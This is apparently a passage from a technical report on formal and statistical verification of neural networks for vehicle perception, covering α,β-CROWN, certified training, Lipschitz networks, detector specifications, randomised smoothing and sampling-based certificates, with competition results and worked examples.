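The α and β in the verifier's name stand for two sets of numbers that it adjusts while it looks for a proof. The α values are slopes. For an undecided ReLU neuron with input z, the best upper line is fixed, but every line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU(z), so the verifier can choose among them. It needs such a lower line wherever a neuron raises the margin. Take a margin with one neuron that lowers it and one that raises it:

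$$y = 1.25 - A + B,\qquad A=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad B=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+1)$$

Both inputs range from −1 to 1, and the true minimum of y is 0.25. Replacing A with its upper line and B with a lower line of slope α gives

$$y \;\ge\; 0.25+\alpha+(\alpha-\tfrac12)\,x_1-(\alpha+\tfrac12)\,x_2 \;\ge\; -0.25-\left|\alpha-\tfrac12\right|$$

A common rule of thumb sets the slope to 1 when the neuron's input reaches further above zero than below it. The input of B runs from −1 to 3, so the rule gives a slope of 1 and a bound of −0.75. A slope of ½ raises the bound to −0.25.

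α,β-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent. It calculates how the bound would respond to a small change in each slope, moves all the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any point without risking a false proof. In a deep network it tunes the slopes of all layers together, because tighter limits on early neurons also narrow the ranges of later ones.

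A bound of −0.25 is still not a proof, so the verifier has to split into cases. In the case where A is on and B is off, the margin is 1.25 − x₁ − x₂, which falls to −0.75 at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1. But B receives 1 at that corner and is on, so the corner doesn't belong to this case. The bound is too low because simple bound propagation still covers the whole square, although the case occupies only a small triangle of it.

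The β values bring the condition for the case into the calculation. B is off only where x₁ − x₂ + 1 is at most 0. Adding β times this quantity, for any β of 0 or more, can therefore only lower y within the case, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on y:

$$y \;\ge\; 1.25-x_1-x_2+\beta\,(x_1-x_2+1)$$

With β = 1, the right-hand side becomes 2.25 − 2x₂, which is never below 0.25, so this case is proved. The verifier tunes the β values and the slopes together by gradient ascent. The other cases are easy because y is at least 0.25 when both neurons are on and at least 1.25 when A is off.

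Splitting only on A would have been quicker here, since the verifier could then settle one half of the problem with a slope of 1 for B and the other half with a slope of 0. In a large network, no known rule always finds the best neuron to split. The conditions for each case therefore have to improve the bound whichever neuron the verifier picks.

### Running many cases at once

A traditional solver works through a separate optimisation problem for each case. In α,β-CROWN, every case requires the same matrix multiplications with different numbers, which graphics processors can do quickly. The verifier stacks many unproved cases into a batch, tunes their slopes and β values together, and discards those whose bound has become positive. It splits the remaining cases on another neuron and repeats until none are left or time runs out. For a small network, one batch can hold thousands of cases.

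The batch has to fit into memory, though. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty with large networks to memory. If two layers have 50,000 neurons each, a full table of the coefficients that link them has 2.5 billion entries, or 10 GB at four bytes each. The card that most competition teams used has 24 GB. Verifiers can save space in convolutional layers, where each neuron depends only on a small patch of the layer below, but the patch grows with every layer they trace back.

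The developers also add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that hold for every real input but rule out some of the impossible values that the linear bounds allow. Another addition removes parts of the region that are already proved. The team says, in a claim that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce in the 2025 competition report, that this cut both problem size and running time by more than half on one family of problems, verifying stability guarantees for neural controllers. Halving the running time is useful, but it offsets only one more undecided neuron if the number of cases really doubles with each one.

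SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in 2026, gives an idea of how much the splitting contributes, because it does no case analysis. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds with tuned slopes. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 544 properties in the regular track, the main part of the competition, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer groups of problems, which explains some of the difference.

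### A verifier written with an AI coding agent

The runner-up, vibecheck, suggests that verifiers have become much quicker to build. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, compared with 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, and 2,679 for PyRAT in third place. α,β-CROWN draws on methods that researchers have been publishing since 2018.

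This is good evidence that a small team can now catch up quickly, but weaker evidence that verifiers will soon handle much larger networks. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, and its developers say only that its branch-and-bound solver may be new. They were also experienced, since both had worked on an older verifier, nnenum, and Bak is one of the competition's organisers. Neither of the two leading tools proved any property of the binarised sign networks.

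### Training a network to be provable

The other half of the argument concerns the networks. Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. A neuron that is always on simply passes its input z along, and for any fixed number t,

$$z = t+\mathrm{ReLU}(z-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-z)$$

One group of competition problems, Relusplitter, deliberately makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. It replaces a decided neuron with two undecided ones by splitting it at a value within the range of its input. Researchers who want whole networks to be provable hope to do the opposite during training, so that fewer neurons are undecided.

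Certified training does this by including the bounds in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on each photograph. Certified training propagates intervals through the network for a region around the photograph, which gives a lower bound on the correct class's score and an upper bound on each rival's. It calculates the loss from these worst-case scores and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Over many repetitions, the intervals narrow and more neurons stay decided across the region.

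But intervals overstate the danger. In the two-neuron example at the start of the report, they gave a radius of 0.625 when the true one was 1.25. A network trained only on interval bounds therefore gives up accuracy to avoid some failures that can't happen. MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces this problem by mixing two losses:

$$L=(1-w)\,L_{\text{attack}}+w\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

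$L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on the worst input that a quick search finds in the region, so it is at most the true worst-case loss, while $L_{\text{interval}}$ is at least that loss. The weight w sets the compromise between the two.

The 2026 competition includes six networks trained this way. Their developer ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The wide networks have more neurons in each layer. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly but for which the verifier found a counterexample.

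| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Correct but refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
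| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

An ordinary network of moderate size classifies about 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certified training therefore lowers accuracy by about 10 or 11 percentage points at the small radius and nearly 40 at the large one, before counting the images that the verifier can't certify.

A faster verifier would help most at the small radius. At that radius, the wide CIFAR-10 network seems less robust than the standard one, with 60.28 per cent certified accuracy against 66.04, but it also has more than twice as many unfinished checks. If all the unfinished checks succeeded, the wide network would reach 74.6 per cent and the standard one 72.6, so nobody can yet say which is more robust. At radius 8/255, a perfect verifier would add less than 1.4 points to either network, and about a fifth of the images have real counterexamples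 that only a different network could remove.

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time. Run one after another, these would take about 35 days of computation without producing an answer. The networks had been trained to be provable, and they process images of only 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. Their developer warns that better certified training has little practical value if the proofs take too long, and the results for the wide network at the small radius suggest that this is already happening.

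### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Another kind of network makes the certificate almost free. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance d can never change its output by more than K·d. Suppose that the margin between the top score and its nearest rival is m at some photograph, and that K is a Lipschitz constant for the margins. The margin can't reach zero until the input has moved by at least

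$$r=\frac{m}{K}$$

so r is a certified radius. K is a property of the weights, and engineers can calculate it once. Certifying a new photograph then takes a single run of the network and a division, however many neurons the network has. There are no cases to split. The method is sound but incomplete, so a small r may mean only that K is too large.

A simple way to bound K is to multiply the constants of the layers. In the first two-neuron example, y = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the weights before and after the ReLU step each have a constant of √2, and ReLU itself has a constant of 1, so the product is 2. The margin at the centre is 2.5, so the radius is 2.5 / 2 = 1.25. The nearest input with y = 0 is exactly 1.25 away.

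That example is unusually favourable, because its first layer stretches every direction by the same factor. In most networks, layers stretch different directions by different amounts, but the product uses each layer's largest stretch. With 20 layers of constant 1.5, the product is above 3,300 and the certified radius shrinks to almost nothing. Designers avoid this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any distance. Each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, so the product is also 1 at any depth. If the whole list of scores has a constant of 1, the difference between two scores has a constant of at most √2, so a margin of 1 certifies a radius of about 0.71.

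Keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, and most earlier networks of this type had no more than 32 million parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reduced the computation needed for each update and trained networks with one and two billion parameters. Each update rotates the matrix slightly. They approximate this rotation with a few multiplications and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

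They also had to drop the usual building blocks of vision networks. Attention, the central operation of the transformers in many recent perception systems, has no simple Lipschitz bound. Convolutions are a problem too, because, as Hu and colleagues prove, a convolution acting on one channel of the image preserves all distances only if it shifts the image or leaves it in place, possibly with the sign reversed. Their network therefore shifts some of its features by one position and uses orthogonal matrices to mix features. Verifiers that rely on linear bounds can handle attention, but so far only in small networks. The two vision transformers in the 2026 competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters each and classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

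The table gives results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. BRONet and LiResNet are earlier Lipschitz networks. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii, which are straight-line distances between images with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
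| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These results show that a network with two billion parameters can produce a certificate for each photograph with hardly any extra computation, but the certified accuracy is less encouraging. Ordinary networks label well over 80 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, while BRONet reached a certified accuracy of 40.7 per cent at the smaller radius when its developers added artificially generated training images. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added only about one percentage point of certified accuracy.

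The radii also cover only very small changes in brightness across a whole image. A 224 × 224-pixel image in three colours has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by the same amount t moves the image by a distance of about 388t. A radius of 1 therefore covers a uniform brightness change of only two-thirds of one grey level out of 255, and a radius of 36/255 covers less than a tenth of a level. A radius of 1 would, however, allow a single value to change from black to full brightness.

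LipNeXt can be compared roughly with certified training on smaller images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a ball of radius 108/255 contains the box in which every value may change by up to 1.95 levels. With extra generated training images, the largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 has an accuracy of 92.7 per cent and a certified accuracy of 55.8 per cent at that radius. The standard MTL-IBP network reaches 83.54 and 66.04 per cent for a box of 2 levels. The LipNeXt network's accuracy is thus about nine points higher and its certified accuracy about ten points lower, although its certificate also covers many inputs outside the box. The higher accuracy may well matter more than the lost certificates in a perception system that has to read every sign on an ordinary day.

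### What has to be proved of a detector

LipNeXt still gives one label to a whole photograph. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a score, so its specification must define which lists are acceptable. A minimal requirement is that an object in the original image remains detected throughout the region. The competition's YOLO problems use a condition of this kind: for every altered image, at least one candidate box must still predict the same object with a score above a preset threshold. For a region R, a threshold τ, and a score $s_i$ that candidate box i gives to the object's class, it reads

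$$\forall x'\in R\;\;\exists i:\quad s_i(x')>\tau$$

The condition is harder to prove than a sign classifier's because different boxes may satisfy it for different images. Proving that one particular box stays above the threshold for every image is sufficient, but a verifier that bounds each box separately may find no such box, even when every image has at least one box above the threshold.

A high score doesn't show that the box is in the right place. Engineers measure the box's placement by intersection over union, the area the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) bound it by using an existing verifier to find a range for each of the four box coordinates, then calculating the lowest value those ranges allow.

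Suppose the correct box is 10 pixels wide and 10 high, and each edge of the predicted box may be off by up to 1 pixel. The simplest approach propagates intervals through the formula. The shared area is at least 8 × 8 = 64. The predicted box has an area of at most 12 × 12 = 144, so the combined area is at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180. The ratio is therefore at least 64/180, or about 0.36, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5. But this bound is too low, because it combines the shared area for the smallest possible predicted box with the area of the largest.

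Cohen and colleagues avoid this contradiction by using the fact that moving one edge towards its correct position always improves the overlap, wherever the other edges are. The worst box must therefore have every edge at one end of its range. Only 16 such boxes exist, and the worst of them is the 8 × 8 box inside the correct one, with an overlap of 0.64. This proves the property from the same coordinate ranges.

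They tested the method on 40 synthetic images of an airport runway, using a small network that takes a 256 × 256 pixel image and outputs a single box. At a noise level of 0.0004, the exact calculation proved an overlap of at least 0.5 for 97.2 per cent of the boxes, compared with 25 per cent for the interval formula. At 0.0008, the figures were 27.8 per cent and zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0008 is about a fifth of one grey level. The overlap calculation took a negligible share of the time, so the remaining weakness is in bounding the network's output.

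During a simulated approach, the detector was least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway, partly because the same pixel error reduces overlap more for a small box. If each edge may be off by one pixel, a box 100 pixels wide and high keeps an overlap of at least 0.96, while a 5-pixel box can fall to 0.36. A traffic sign is equally small in the image when a car first has to detect it, so a single overlap threshold would be very lenient for near signs and nearly impossible to meet for distant ones.

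Even a proof of both conditions would leave gaps. Most detectors finish with non-maximum suppression, which deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one. Cohen and colleagues leave this step to future work, so a correct box can satisfy the specification and then be deleted because a badly placed box scores slightly higher. Neither condition rules out false detections, such as a pedestrian who isn't there, which could make a car brake for no reason. To rule them out, engineers would have to prove that every candidate box without an object stays below the threshold, which may mean hundreds more conditions for each image.

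A later network in the perception stack may also tolerate far less noise than the detector. Cohen and colleagues compared their results with proofs that Kouvaros, Lomuscio and others published in 2023 for a network that locates points on the runway after the detector has cropped it. All the detector's test boxes were provably stable up to a noise level of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but the later network met the same standard only up to 10⁻⁸. Cohen and colleagues use the smaller number as the limit for the two networks together and call this combination naive. It doesn't account for changes in the crop. When noise moves the detector's box, the crop shifts too, and the later network receives an image outside the region its proof covers.

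## The case for approximate and statistical certificates

Supporters of small modules and supporters of provable design both choose a network to suit the proof. A third group starts with the network a car maker wants to use and looks for the strongest guarantee available for it, even if that guarantee allows a small share of failures or a small chance of being wrong. A full proof improves safety only if the network it covers is used in a car, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem" after seven competitions.

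The methods here certify very different claims, but nearly all of them rely on random samples, so their certificates hold with a stated confidence. A confidence of 99.9 per cent means that the procedure has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a false certificate.

| Method | What it guarantees | For which network |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | The same label for every image within a certain distance | A new classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies |
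| Sampling bound | At most a stated share of the region fails | The original network |
| Listing safe regions | At most a stated share of each listed box fails | The original network |
| Conformal bounds | All outputs stay within limits for all but a stated share of random changes | The original network |

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier out of an existing one. It adds random noise to every pixel value, runs the existing classifier on many noisy copies of the image, and returns the label with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, write the new classifier g as

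$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here f is the original network, or base classifier, and η is Gaussian noise, an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Suppose the winning label gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half. Then g returns the same label for every image within the straight-line distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

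A bell curve has a share p of its area below the point $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For p = 0.99, this point is 2.33, so the radius is 1.16 when σ = 0.5 and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The formula doesn't depend on the layers or neurons of f, because the proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced the same vote. That classifier splits the space of images along a flat boundary. If 99 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the near side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away. Moving the image a distance d straight towards it reduces the winning share to

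$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, the share is still about 91 per cent after a move of 0.5 and falls to one half at 1.16. No classifier with the same vote can lose votes faster. The radius is also the largest that the vote alone can justify, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond it.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning label, then another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as the base classifier, the 100,100 forward passes took 110 seconds per image. The table shows their results, with the noise level that worked best at each radius.

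| Radius | σ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

At a radius of 1, this is well above the 22.4 per cent of the largest LipNeXt network, although smoothing needs many forward passes and sampling error could make its certificate wrong. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) says that no earlier certification method could handle ImageNet models. It also cites several negative results suggesting an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed classifiers.

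The base classifier has to recognise images under heavy noise. With σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 128 grey levels out of 255, far more than the changes the certificate covers. An ordinary network has not been trained on such images, so engineers usually retrain it with noise added. Smoothing works with any architecture, but it does not certify an existing network as it stands.

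The vehicle must also run the vote, which takes time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter needed 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet photograph from 100 noisy copies, and a car at 100 km/h travels about four metres in that time. Their program returned no label for 12 per cent of the photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on only 1 per cent, but at the same time per copy, each photograph would take 15 seconds. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the time needed for prediction and certification as the method's main weakness. Faster hardware helps, but the vote has to share it with many other perception tasks.

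An attacker can also exploit abstention. Near the edge of the certified radius, the winning label may have only just over half the votes, so a program that counts a limited number of copies often can't determine the winner. It will rarely return a wrong label there, but it may abstain, which can be as bad as a wrong label when a planner relies on the classifier to identify a stop sign.

### The same radius on a crop and on a full frame

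As with LipNeXt, a fixed radius covers a smaller uniform change when an image has more values. The limit per value is the radius divided by the square root of the number of values. At a radius of 1.16, each of the 2,700 values in a 30 × 30 colour crop can change by about 5.7 grey levels out of 255. For a 640 × 640 colour frame, which has 1,228,800 values, the limit is about 0.27 levels.

The frame certificate still has some use against changes confined to the sign, since it allows each of the 2,700 values that show the sign to move by 5.7 levels. It is weak against changes to the whole picture, such as a slight fall in brightness.

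Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter point out that a higher-resolution image can tolerate more noise before its content disappears. Suppose a camera takes the same picture with twice as many pixels in each direction. Averaging each 2 × 2 block halves the noise, so σ can double. The radius and the square root of the number of values then both double, so the limit per value stays the same.

That argument works when the same object fills a larger image, but a wider frame around a distant sign adds road, sky and trees while the sign still occupies 30 × 30 pixels. Noise that hides the sign in the crop also hides it in the frame, so engineers can't raise σ to make up for the extra pixels, and the difference between 5.7 and 0.27 levels remains for small signs.

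### Smoothing for detectors, segmentation and image transformations

A detector outputs numbers, such as the positions of a box's edges, so a vote between labels isn't enough. Median smoothing, which Chiang, Curry and colleagues proposed in 2020, runs the detector on noisy copies and takes the median of each number. If the image moves by a distance d, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original outputs:

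$$\Phi(-d/\sigma)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(d/\sigma)$$

With σ = 0.5 and d = 0.25, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. Suppose the left edge of the box is at pixel 98 at the 31st percentile and pixel 103 at the 69th. Then the median left edge lies between 98 and 103 for every image within a distance of 0.25. With such a range for each edge, the corner calculation that Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues use for runway detectors would give a guaranteed overlap. But the detector may return a different number of boxes for each noisy copy, so engineers also need a rule for deciding which boxes belong to the same object.

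A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as road, pavement or car, and a planner can use the labels to find free space. Smoothing can take a separate vote for each pixel, but the certificate should hold for all of them together. SegCertify, a method from 2021, certifies a pixel only if its winning label gets at least a fraction τ of the votes, and abstains on the rest. All the certified pixels then have the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ).

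Certifying more pixels makes at least one false certificate more likely, so the confidence for each pixel has to be higher. Certifying one pixel at τ = 0.75 with 99.9 per cent confidence takes 25 noisy copies if they all agree. For an output of 256 × 512 pixels, splitting the permitted risk equally among the 131,072 pixels raises this to only 65 copies.

The more serious loss comes from pixels on which the copies disagree. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, SegCertify abstained on 7 to 39 per cent of pixels, depending on σ and τ. AdaptiveCertify, a later method designed to leave fewer pixels uncertified, abstained on 5 to 28 per cent. Even 5 per cent could matter a lot if the uncertified pixels lie along the edge of the road or on a distant pedestrian.

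Smoothing can apply random transformations instead of pixel noise. For brightness, it adds one random number to all the pixels in each copy, and the vote certifies a range of brightness changes. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a winning share of 99 per cent, that range is 0.23 in either direction, or 59 grey levels, as long as no pixel goes beyond black or white. The calculation is the same for a crop and a full frame because only one number varies.

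Smoothing suits brightness changes because two in a row equal one change by their sum. Rotations are harder because rotating a grid of pixels requires interpolation, so two small rotations don't produce exactly the same image as a single larger one. The certificate has to allow for the difference. In 2022, Hao, Ying and colleagues adapted smoothing to a wider set of transformations with a method called GSmooth.

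### Estimating the failing share of a region

A sampling bound leaves the network unchanged and gives up the claim about every input. Engineers draw n random inputs from the region and run the network on each. If a share q of the region fails, the chance that none of the n samples fails is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to one in a thousand gives

$$q = 1-0.001^{1/n}$$

If none of 10,000 samples fails, at most about 0.07 per cent of the region fails, with 99.9 per cent confidence. This bound doesn't depend on the number of network parameters or pixels. A large detector takes longer to certify than a small sign classifier only because each forward pass takes longer.

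An adversarial input may exist even when random sampling finds none. For example, a deliberately simple classifier for a 30 × 30 colour crop might have a margin that falls by the sum of all the pixel changes. If each of the 2,700 values can rise or fall by up to 10 levels, random changes mostly cancel out, and their sum is typically around 300. With a starting margin of 3,000, a random sample changes the answer less than once in 10²¹ tries, so ten thousand samples would almost certainly find no failure. Yet an attacker who raises every value by only two levels lowers the margin by 5,400 and changes the answer.

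Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) argue in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* that treating input uncertainty as random is often more realistic than assuming the worst case. They define safety as a condition on the network's outputs, for example that the score for "stop" stays above the score for "yield". Their method fits a simple shape, such as an ellipse, around sampled outputs and checks whether the whole shape satisfies the condition. The shape also shows the engineer where the outputs lie.

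If p is now the number of adjustable numbers that describe the shape, ε the share of outputs that may fall outside it, and δ the permitted chance of error, the method needs

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\delta+p\right)$$

samples. Anderson and Sojoudi tested a network with 5 inputs, two hidden layers and 2 outputs. They described the ellipse with three numbers and set ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which required 291 samples. The calculation took about 15 seconds on a laptop and showed that at least 90 per cent of the outputs were safe, with a confidence of 99.999 per cent.

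The shape that fits the outputs most tightly isn't always the best for proving safety. In a second example, the outputs fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), and an output is safe if its second number is at least −0.5, so all the outputs are safe. The smallest circle around the triangle is centred at (1, 0) and reaches down to −1, so it fails the check. A larger circle centred at (1, 1) reaches down only to −0.41 and passes. The method therefore looks for a shape that is both small and safe, instead of finding the tightest shape and then checking it.

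The formula does not include network size, but p can depend on the number of outputs. A ball around all 43 scores of a sign classifier has 44 adjustable numbers, one for each coordinate of its centre and one for its radius, and requires about 102,000 samples when ε and δ are both 0.001. A ball around the 21,125 outputs of the miniature YOLO from the verification competition would require about 42 million. An engineer can avoid this by reducing the outputs to a single margin before sampling, but then learns nothing else about them.

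DeepPAC, which Li, Yang and colleagues published in 2022, fits a linear function to the network's score differences across the region, instead of fitting a shape to its outputs. It also finds an error limit that holds for all but a small share of the inputs. The worst case of a linear function over a box of pixel changes is easy to calculate, and DeepPAC accepts the region if the margin in that case is still positive after subtracting the error limit. This check can detect a steady downward trend like the one in the simple classifier above, which random sampling misses. It can still overlook a rare input on which the network behaves very differently from the linear function.

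### Listing the safe parts of a region

An engineer can't locate the failures from a single percentage. One counterexample is even less informative, since it may be an isolated point or part of a large failing area. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a method, ε-ProVe, that lists the parts of a region where the property holds. ε-ProVe relies on samples because counting the safe inputs exactly is at least as hard as the NP-complete verification problem.

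ε-ProVe starts with the whole region as one box and draws a few thousand random inputs from it. It adds the box to the safe list if all the inputs satisfy the property, and to the unsafe list if they all fail. If the results are mixed, it cuts the box in two, preferably where the cut best separates the safe samples from the failing ones, and repeats the process on both parts. It stops when no mixed boxes remain or when they become too small, and leaves undecided boxes off the safe list.

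Each safe box comes with a sampling bound. To guarantee that at least a share R of every listed box is safe, with confidence α for the whole list of m boxes, ε-ProVe needs

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\!\left(1-\alpha^{1/m}\right)}{\ln R}$$

samples per box. With R = 99.5 per cent, α = 99.9 per cent and up to 10,000 boxes, this is about 3,200. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500.

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Share listed as safe | Reference value | Time |
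|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s |
| Robot navigation 3 | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93% | 75.5 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 26.9 s |

The reference value for the small network comes from an exact count that took 234 minutes. For the others, Marzari and colleagues estimated it from a million random samples, which took less than a second but gave no locations. They also used an exact method to check all 252 boxes listed for another small network. Only two boxes contained failures, which filled less than 0.05 per cent of each of the two, well below the 0.5 per cent that the bound allows.

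The guarantee about how much of the safe area ε-ProVe finds is much weaker. Let ε be the width of the smallest permitted box, as a share of each input's range, and suppose the true safe area consists of boxes at least k times as wide. ε-ProVe may lose up to one strip of width ε at each end of a box, in every dimension. With d inputs, it is therefore guaranteed to find at least

$$\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^{d}$$

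of the safe area. For k = 10, this is 64 per cent with two inputs, 33 per cent with five, and 0.7 per cent with 22. With the 2,700 values of a small colour crop, it is practically zero.

The theorem also requires εᵈ to be larger than 1 − R. With five inputs and R = 99.5 per cent, ε must then be more than a third of the range, so k can't exceed 2 and the formula guarantees no coverage. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good coverage for ACAS Xu in the table, which is an experimental result.

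Marzari and colleagues didn't test any image networks. Cutting a region into boxes is impractical when 2,700 pixel values vary independently, but d is only the number of quantities that vary independently. For one photograph under different brightness and contrast settings, d is 2, even if the network has 50 million parameters. ε-ProVe could then show an engineer the settings at which a sign classifier works.

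Preimage approximation has the same aim but gives a stronger guarantee. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe it as backward analysis, because it starts from the required output and looks for inputs that provably lead to it. The first two-neuron example, y = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how this can work. When both inputs range from −1.5 to 1.5, about 91 per cent of the square is safe, meaning that y is positive. The linear bounds for the two neurons give

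$$y\;\ge\;-0.5-x_1$$

so every point with x₁ below −0.5 is safe. This strip covers a third of the square. Splitting on the first neuron gives two new bounds, which prove about 70 per cent of the square safe. Splitting on both neurons makes the bounds exact and recovers the full 91 per cent.

Every point in the areas on such a list is safe, whereas an ε-ProVe box may contain some failures. The areas can also have slanted sides, so they often fit the safe set better than boxes do. PREMAP, a tool by Zhang, Kwiatkowska and others, builds its lists from linear bounds in this way and uses random samples only to estimate how much of the safe set it has covered. But its soundness comes from bound propagation, so undecided neurons cause the same problems as in ordinary verification. ε-ProVe avoids this because it only runs the network.

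### Conformal bounds for segmentation networks

Conformal inference is a statistical method that uses a set of earlier samples to predict a range for the next one. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) applies it to segmentation networks. The large number of outputs makes this difficult. For CamVid, a dataset of road scenes, the network produces a score for each of 12 classes at each of 720 × 960 pixels, or about 8.3 million numbers.

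The simplest version of the method first runs the network on some randomly changed copies of one image. From these it takes an average value for each output and a scale, which is the largest deviation from that average. It then draws a second set of m random copies, the calibration set. For each copy it records a single number, the largest deviation of any output relative to its scale:

$$s=\max_k\frac{|y_k-c_k|}{t_k}$$

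Here $y_k$ is an output, $c_k$ is its average and $t_k$ is its scale. The method sorts the $m$ values of $s$ and takes one near the top as a limit for $s$, which gives a range for every output at once. Each copy contributes only one number, so the method doesn't need a separate confidence for each of the 8.3 million outputs.

With 8,000 calibration copies and the second-largest s as the limit, the ranges hold for at least 99.9 per cent of random changes, with 99.7 per cent confidence. The method then checks each pixel. If the "road" score lies between 6 and 8 and no other class can exceed 5, the label "road" is stable. If "pavement" can instead reach 6.5, the pixel's status is unknown.

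Independent ranges are often too wide because they allow combinations of scores that never occur together. Hashemi and colleagues therefore trained a small ReLU network to approximate the large one. A conventional verifier bounded the small network's outputs, and conformal inference added a margin for the difference between the two networks. But the small network could approximate the large one poorly, and the verifier ran out of time or memory when many pixels could change.

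Hashemi and colleagues' follow-up paper replaces the small network with what they call a clipping block. To keep the calculation manageable, they first compress the scores to a smaller number of main directions of variation. They then form the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains the outputs for several thousand random copies. For each calibration copy, the block finds a point in the hull as close as possible to the network's output, and conformal inference bounds the remaining distance. The hull plus this margin gives the final set of possible outputs. The block needs no training and allows changes anywhere in the image.

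| Images | Parameters | Image size | Share of changes covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 512 × 512 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 304 × 304 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
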